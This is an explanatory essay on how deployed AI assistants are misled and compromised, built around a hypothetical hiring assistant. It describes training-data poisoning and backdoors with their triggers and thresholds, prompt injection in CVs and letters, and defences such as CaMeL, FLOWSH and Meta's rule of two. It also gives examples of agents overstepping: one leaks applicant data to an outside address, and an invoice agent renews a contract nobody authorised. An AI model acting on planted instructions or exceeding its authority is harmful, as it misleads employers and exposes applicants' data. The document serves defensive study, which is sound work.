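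Someone looking at ten search results can see that nine of the sites don't mention a claim, and can leave the question open. A chatbot gives the user a single answer, and it tends to answer rather than leave the question open. In NewsGuard's general audit in August 2024, chatbots gave false information in 18% of responses and declined to debunk the claim in another 31%. A year later they answered every time, and 35% of responses were false (NewsGuard, 2025). The share of responses that avoided both failures rose from 51% to 65%, but the share that gave false information nearly doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to fewer refusals and to web access. In January 2026 the rate of false answers was still above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

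Users also see less about where a claim came from. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda material without mentioning the network's links to Russia. In the ISD study, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, and listed it beside verified sources. A reader who distrusts RT would not recognise the article as RT's, and software that blocks only RT's own domain would not block it.

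Natanzi and Tang list several defences for retrieval, including approved sources, labels that record where a text came from, and checks for outdated documents. These help where a reliable list is possible. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot still repeated 38% of the pro-China claims across the two languages. The employer can't use an approved list for reference letters, because most referees are strangers.

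The employer can check the letter through a route the applicant does not control, such as calling the former company on a number found independently. This confirms who the referee is, but a genuine referee can still exaggerate. If the assistant looks up the company online instead, it may encounter a data void, where the only page about the company was written by the applicant who invented it.

Someone also has to start the check. A recruiter who reads the letter might notice a free email address or a job title that doesn't fit the CV. If the assistant reads the letter, writes the score and sends the invitation by itself, the first person with a chance to notice is the interviewer, and by then another candidate may have lost the interview place.

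## Training data: influence that is in place before deployment

A false web page can mislead a chatbot that reads it while answering a question. If an AI company has also collected the page as training text, the page can affect the next model's weights, and the effect remains after the owner takes the page down. *Data poisoning* means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. In the formula from the first section, the attacker writes part of D, which changes θ = Train(D).

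Researchers have now run experiments large enough to partly answer whether a few hundred documents among billions have any effect on a model.

### How a document changes the weights

In pretraining, software repeats a short cycle:

1. It draws a batch of passages from D.
2. At each position in a passage, the model computes a probability for the token that actually comes next.
3. The software calculates a *loss*, which is high if the model gave the actual tokens low probabilities.
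4. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

For a passage of T tokens, the loss and the adjustment are

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}; θ)

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Neither line has a term for who wrote the passage or why.

A document that appears once in training changes the weights very little, and later steps on other text may undo the change. But planted text can have an influence out of proportion to its share of D. If an invented phrase occurs in only 250 planted documents, no other text in D shows a different continuation. Training on the rest of D can still weaken what the model has learned about the phrase, because it adjusts the same weights.

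The attacker publishes the text months before anyone uses the model, and needs no account with the employer to influence its hiring assistant. If the employer catches a dishonest applicant, it can close the applicant's account and delete the CV. Closing a poisoner's accounts doesn't change the parameters θ, which contain no separate entry for the planted text that anyone could delete. An employer that only rents the model has to rely on the AI company to retrain it without the text, or to train it further and test whether the effect is gone.

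An attacker who plants text on the web gives up a good deal of control, because they don't know which companies will collect it, whether those companies' filters will remove it, or when a model trained on it will appear. If the attack works, though, every customer of that model uses the same affected weights.

### Backdoors, shifted beliefs and general degradation

A *backdoor* is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Let θ′ be the weights of a poisoned model, c an ordinary context and t the trigger. Then

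p(y | c; θ′) ≈ p(y | c; θ)

but the two models' distributions differ sharply once the context is c + t. A test without t can't reveal the difference. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and without the trigger the models' output was no more garbled than that of clean models. The trigger also has to get into the context somehow. With the hiring assistant, an applicant could put it in a CV, which would combine poisoned training data with a planted document.

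A *shifted belief* needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the slanted answer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also trained models to favour one product over a competitor, or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. A model trained on hundreds of pages praising a worthless certificate might overrate the certificate's holders for every employer that uses the model. Companies routinely publish praise of their own products, so it is hard to say where poisoning begins in such a case.

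*General degradation* makes the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1%. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted, tested both on clean text, and found that the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

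Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

If the exponent a is 2, halving the amount of poison cuts the damage to a quarter, and if a is 1, it cuts the damage in half. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, because the loss is flat at the best setting of the weights and a small displacement raises it only in proportion to the square of its size. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so it is risky to estimate the damage to a large model from a small one. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, because they wanted to lower overall quality.

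Some people are trying to cause this kind of damage. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed AI companies' web crawlers text meant to sabotage their models. A source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism said the campaign could in theory do serious harm if it reached a large enough scale, but the report is not evidence that it has damaged any models.

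### Getting text into the corpus

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter training data and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could do this in practice. They examined ten image datasets, most with captions, that consist of lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainer compiled the list. In the meantime some domain names expire, and whoever buys one can change what it serves. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. The researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered.

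Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do can preserve the bad edit. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot, although they expected bans and edit limits to keep a real attacker below that figure. They made no edits to test the estimate.

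The study showed that the attack was practical but found no sign that anyone had carried it out. The researchers searched one dataset for domains that had changed both owner and content, and the only match belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. Six of the ten datasets now publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Checking downloads against these hashes stops later substitution but also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

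Wikipedia's importance for language models depends on the corpus. It made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and from that Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculated that an attacker could reach nearly 0.3% of the data through Wikipedia alone. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus. Most of the text now comes from ordinary web pages, so they studied whether comments that strangers leave on such pages end up in training data. Their estimate has three factors:

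P(included) = P(page has comments) · P(comment extracted) · P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Each factor assumes that the text has passed the previous stage.

**Comments on the page (0.034).** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found a recognisable comment system on 3.4% of them.

Before training, extraction software converts each page's code to plain text and discards menus and other clutter. Graf's team replaced the comments with test text in saved copies of pages, rather than posting on real sites, and 71.9% of the replacements were still there after conversion.

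**Filtering (0.055).** The remaining pages went through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar properties kept 28.8% of the pages. An English check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that were left. About 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

The result, about 0.13%, is the chance that text planted on a random page in the crawl reaches the final corpus. It is this low mainly because most pages have no comments. For a page with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The share of the corpus that an attacker controls would also depend on how many pages the attacker wrote to.

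The filters also assess the whole page, so a bad comment can pass if the article is good. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Most pages therefore failed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. The overall estimate could be too high, because some sites have protections against automated comments that a saved page doesn't show. It could be too low for an attacker who chooses pages likely to pass. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately.

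Advertisements also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, but the plain text that the software extracts doesn't include any content from automatically placed advertisements.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence against poisoning. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural planted text but preserved about two thirds of the slanted claims, which is unsurprising, since a good rewrite keeps a document's claims. This suggests that rewriting would work better against some backdoors than against poisoning that shifts a model's beliefs.

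### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure an attacker's power by the share of the training data the attacker controls, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share would have to plant more documents, which should make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

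They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). For each size, the training text had about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which makes 12 combinations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which adds another 12. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times.

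The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. Perplexity rose by more than 200, where a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 100 documents, it did not work at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model they were

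420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the training text. For the smallest model they were 0.0035%, more than 20 times the share, with a similar result. If success had required 0.1% of the text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to affect the largest model.

Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. They also suspect that the effect depends on how many training steps include some poisoned text. Neither explanation implies that 250 poisoned documents is a general threshold, and a different behaviour might need far more.

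The effect can also fade. In a related experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger worked almost every time at first. They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. It fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to say why.

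Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the planted text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. On this view, the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the corpus, and the number of documents is secondary. But the defender's advantage is smaller if a few hundred documents are enough, since the defender would have to filter out nearly all of them without knowing what to look for.

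### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive *post-training*, which covers fine-tuning and any further training, such as training to use tools.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had tested this a year earlier on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of each model's pretraining text with one of four attacks, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Three of the attacks persisted. They made models produce gibberish after a trigger, repeat the prompt after a trigger, or shift their beliefs. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but after safety training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Safety training includes examples of refusing such requests, so it directly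 counteracts this attack. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behavior, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

Graf's team used poisoned training data to bias models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters towards one company in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They counted how often a model gave a higher probability to the statement that favoured the attacker's choice. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised this share by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

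Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent through clean post-training that included instruction tuning, safety training and practice with tools. The backdoor survived, and triggering it made the agent take an unsafe action of the attacker's choosing on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

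These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent takes the action in at least one of 32 attempts, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. In a single attempt, the largest model took the action 50.9% of the time, and the smallest 0.7%. Results also varied between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle size. In the paper's other main setting, the largest model reached only 10.5%, even with 32 attempts. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

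| Study | Largest model | Poison in pretraining | Planted effect | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | Three backdoors and shifted beliefs | All but one backdoor persisted |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 250 documents, or 0.00016% | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Up to 0.1% | Preference for a company | Mostly gone in the larger models |
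| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% | Unsafe agent action | Persisted, more often in larger models |

### Why the findings differ

The 250 documents and the 92% come from different studies and should not be combined. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the agent did not take the unsafe action in any of five training runs, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each run was a single trial, but the result fits Anthropic's warning that gibberish is easy to teach. An unsafe action, by contrast, has to appear in the right form, in the middle of a task, after further training on other things.

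The opposite trends with size are harder to explain. Hu's three model sizes were all trained on the same amount of text and poison, while Graf's larger models were trained on more of both. The planted effects also differ. A preference for Boeing competes with a lot of genuine writing about aircraft, and instruction tuning changes how a model answers questions in general. Post-training may never include a backdoor's trigger, and so may leave the backdoor uncorrected. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations.

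Zhang, Rando and colleagues, however, found that shifted beliefs did persist in models larger than Graf's, so that account is inconclusive. The two teams also used different fine-tuning data, and nobody has yet varied one condition at a time to find out which difference matters. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that clean post-training can remove some planted effects, but that a developer can't rely on it.

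None of these experiments shows what would happen to a frontier model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, far below the scale of the leading systems. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained on about 5% of the text in a full OLMo run. Hu and colleagues point out that developers now often add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that the effect of this phase on planted text is unknown. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes.

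Graf's 0.13% applies to one published set of filters. The leading companies may crawl different sites, drop comments, buy licensed text or filter more strictly, and outsiders can't check. That secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to design text that will pass. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs and see which ones survive. A company could learn more about its own exposure this way than from any of the public experiments.

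### Fine-tuning data as a second entry point

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers usually check them more carefully. Publishing a web page isn't enough to get text into most of them. But contractors write many of the examples, and smaller developers download datasets and partly trained models that others have published.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the same kind of poisoning only made OpenAI's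 older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer "Sure" and stop, without producing anything harmful.

An attacker can also publish a model that is already poisoned. As an experiment, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A digital signature on a downloaded model confirms who released the file and helps protect it from tampering along the way, but does not show what text the model was trained on.

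Backdoors from this stage may be harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors they planted through fine-tuning survived later safety training, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* says that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove such backdoors from a deployed model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues object that Hubinger's team used large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider may not be able to do. This objection applies less to someone who publishes a poisoned model, because that person controls all of the fine-tuning.

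*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a case similar to the hiring assistant, in which poisoned fine-tuning made a model misclassify security alerts. An employer that fine-tunes its assistant on past hiring decisions takes a similar risk. Applicants control only the CVs in that data. A recruiter who consistently favoured friends, or a contractor who entered false decisions, controls decisions that the model learns to predict. The employer can cancel that person's login on the day they leave, but the assistant will go on scoring applicants by what it learned from their decisions until somebody finds the bad examples, removes them and repeats the fine-tuning from a clean copy of the model.

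## Authority: how influence over text becomes influence over actions

A planted instruction, a forged reference or a poisoned training set can change what the hiring assistant writes. But an applicant gets an interview only when the employer's software acts on that output, using permissions that no applicant has. The fourth premise is that the system around the model gives its output this authority.

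### A compiler with two masters

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to the system directory that held the statistics file.

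The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler was a *confused deputy* because it held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

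Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't get the compiler to write there using Tymshare's authority.

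### Why a model is harder to fix

The remedy depends on the compiler's code keeping its two jobs separate. One line writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. The hiring assistant has no such lines, because it computes a tool call from the system prompt, the recruiter's request and the CV together, and the call doesn't record which passage led to it. If the software offered the model one capability from the recruiter and another from the applicant, the CV could influence which one the model used.

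David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to limit the damage it can do. When a model can call tools, he puts the impact of an injection at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. If A is again the set of things the assistant can do, the worst case is

W = max harm(a), over all a in A

W does not include the probability that the model obeys a planted instruction, so better training makes the worst case less likely but no less severe. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit an LLM.

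OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes a related measure that accounts for checks outside the model. An agent's *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. If a recruiter must approve every invitation, sending one no longer counts towards this maximum, but drafting one still does.

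### Sources and sinks

OpenAI applies *source-sink analysis* to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds.

In the hiring assistant, the applicant's documents are always a source. The sinks depend on what the employer has connected.

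| Version | Sources | Sinks | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only scores applications | CV, letters, portfolio page | The score, if recruiters rely on it | A weaker applicant takes someone else's interview |
| Can also send email | The same | Messages from the employer's address | Strangers receive fraudulent messages that appear to come from the employer |
| Can also read other applicants' files | The same, plus everything in those files | Email, and any web request | Other people's references and interview notes leave the company |

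The email version can leak little about other applicants, because it has only one application in its context. Access to the other files makes the same email tool much more dangerous. It also exposes the model to text from more sources, since applicants and referees wrote much of what is in those files.

Without the email tool, the third version could still leak data, because the assistant also opens portfolio pages. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) points out that a request to an attacker's web server reveals the requested address to the attacker. If the model can compose the address, it can put private data in it, so a tool for reading is also a sink. To prevent this, the employer's software could fetch the exact link from the application before the model opens any other file. ChatGPT's check for such leaks, Safe Url, either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation,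 or blocks the transfer.

The analysis helps least with the version that only scores, because its sink is the score, and the employer can't disconnect that without abandoning the product.

### Removing authority when untrusted text arrives

David C cites a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For an assistant working for a recruiter and reading an applicant's CV, the remaining privileges would be

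P = P_recruiter ∩ P_applicant

or only what both people may do. An injection then gains the applicant nothing. Each further author shrinks the set, and an anonymous web page leaves almost nothing in it.

The rule, taken literally, also stops the assistant from working, because applicants aren't allowed to write scores. The employer has to make an exception, and conventional code can keep it narrow by accepting only one number between 0 and 100, for the application the recruiter selected. The applicant can still influence that number, but can't use the exception to send email or change another record.

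Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a coarser rule that is easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't be split into separate sessions with fresh context windows, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. According to UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, the task often fixes one of the three, so the designer has to remove another. An assistant that reads CVs always takes in untrusted content. The employer can let it search all the applicant files but not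 send anything, or let it write to an applicant but not access the other files.

Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C, untrusted input and the power to change state, as safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, a CV can get its author an undeserved booking from the hiring assistant without using any private data. Meta says that the rule targets the most severe consequences and does not cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an answer. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

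### Patterns for an agent that has to read

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, and instead propose six patterns for agents with a limited job.

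| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | The answer for the attacker's own document |
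| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside data, and another reads it without tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends outside data to models without tools | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The earlier step that used the message |

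One of their ten case studies is an assistant that screens résumés. In the simplest design, a single model reads all the résumés at once, so each score can depend on every document:

s_i = g(CV₁, CV₂, …, CV_n; criteria)

A planted instruction can then raise its author's score and lower those of rivals. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each résumé and returns only a score, or fixed fields such as years of experience:

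s_i = g(CV_i; criteria)

Changing one CV can now change only that CV's score, and ordinary code sorts the results. An applicant can still push others down the ranking by inflating their own score, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an especially good-looking CV would do the same.

Recruiters also want a written explanation of the ranking, which is harder to protect. In the proposed design, a privileged model writes a template from the recruiter's question and the job advertisement, with blanks for facts such as the difference in experience between two candidates. Models without tools fill in the blanks from the résumés. The privileged model never reads a résumé, but text in a résumé can still cause the model that reads it to report experience that the applicant doesn't have.

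### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. For the hiring assistant, a plan might look like this:

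```
cv = read_application("Okafor")
score = quarantined_model("Score this CV from 0 to 100", cv)
save_score("Okafor", score)
```

The privileged model finishes the plan before the quarantined model reads the CV. Whatever the CV contains, the quarantined model can only return a value for `score`, and no value can add a line to the plan that sends an email. This property is called *control-flow integrity*, and it holds even if the quarantined model follows the planted text completely.

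A fixed plan doesn't protect the values used in it. If the plan is to find a referee's address in a letter and write to it, planted text can make the quarantined model return a different address. The interpreter will then follow the plan exactly and write to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, as Hardy did his, but they describe data, while Hardy's granted access to a file.

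The tags carry over to anything derived from the value. Kim and colleagues, who use the same kind of labels, give the rule for combining them. Text derived from two documents may go only to people allowed to read both:

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Okafor and the recruiters may read the CV, but only the recruiters may read a confidential reference, then only the recruiters may read a summary of both.

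Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. An email policy could require that every recipient be permitted to read everything in the message. This would stop the assistant from sending Okafor the summary, whether the attempt resulted from an attack or a mistake.

### What the protection costs

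*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL ran without security policies, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plan. When every agent used CaMeL, completion on 112 multi-step professional tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

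In a separate test with 949 attack trials per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might have succeeded.

Most of the failed tasks needed an action that the agent could identify only after seeing some data, and by then the plan was fixed. For the same reason, CaMeL completed none of the tasks that Li and colleagues chose because no agent could plan them in advance. The smaller loss for stronger models suggests that better planners anticipate more of what they might find, though never all of it.

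This kind of protection has greater drawbacks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for situations such as an unexpected pop-up. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in the simpler benchmark used earlier to test CaMeL. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers couldn't add branches to the plan, but false content on the screen could make the quarantined model misreport what it saw and send the agent down an existing branch that suited the attacker. The paper calls this *branch steering*.

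Kim and colleagues reduced the burden by tracking data while a command runs, without requiring a complete plan. Their system, FLOWSH, controls the *shell*, the text interface through which an agent runs programs. It records which files and websites a command reads, and holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the policy. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall data once a server has received it. Labels stay attached to files between sessions so that an assistant's notes don't lose the record of where their text came from.

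The researchers compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. Nineteen cases is a small sample, but this test matches David C's worst case much better than one that counts how often a model refuses.

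Asking for fewer approvals matters because people get used to granting them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. This suggests that a recruiter who has approved a hundred ordinary invitations may not look closely at the next one. The 93% is not an error rate, since many of those requests presumably deserved approval.

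OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a cruder approach, an optional setting that turns off features an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI released it for organisations' accounts in February and for personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages and cannot act as an agent. Willison welcomed the fact that the restrictions do not rely on evaluation by an AI system, which an attacker might subvert. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

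### Who writes the policies

A policy protects only against what its author thought of. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. No attacker is involved, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. A policy that checks only the vendor and the amount may still let the payment through.

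CaMeL's policies also examine one tool call at a time. An employer might want every rejected applicant to receive a reply eventually, which no single call can violate. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, using a logic in which such a rule reads

Always(rejected ⇒ Eventually(notified))

If a possible path through the plan breaks the rule, the software sends that path to the planner and requests a new plan. The check is conservative about loops, so it can reject a safe plan.

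Systems made of several agents can lose CaMeL's protection when the agents communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled the text as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated that request as if it came from a user and sent out the applicants' details. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query passes a surname separately from the command. This stopped every attack in their tests and lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

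The guarantees also depend on the software being correct. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified cases in which CaMeL's interpreter leaves a value labelled as trusted although it depends on untrusted data. The same work defines a stricter goal than control-flow integrity. Leaving aside runs that never finish, an agent meets it if changing the untrusted text r to any other text r′ has no effect on what it does in response to a request q:

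p(actions | q, r) = p(actions | q, r′)

CaMeL does not meet this standard, because untrusted values can determine which planned branch runs. The hiring assistant can't meet it either, because it is useful only if the score it saves depends on the CV.

### Whether the boundary has moved

These designs are a good answer to the claim that a decisive trust decision has to happen inside the model. In CaMeL, a model may mistake a sentence in a CV for a command, but the mistake can't add a tool call. The third premise is still true of the model, but the system no longer relies on the model to separate instructions from data when choosing actions. An employer that builds the assistant this way puts part of the trust boundary back into code that people can read and test, as Anderson wanted.

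The protection depends on certain inputs being trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan doesn't stop an injection in the user's own message, so a recruiter who pastes an applicant's email into a request may let the applicant influence the plan. Kim and colleagues also assume that the model and the descriptions of its tools are trustworthy. Outsiders can influence the model through its training data, and the descriptions through tools that other companies supply.

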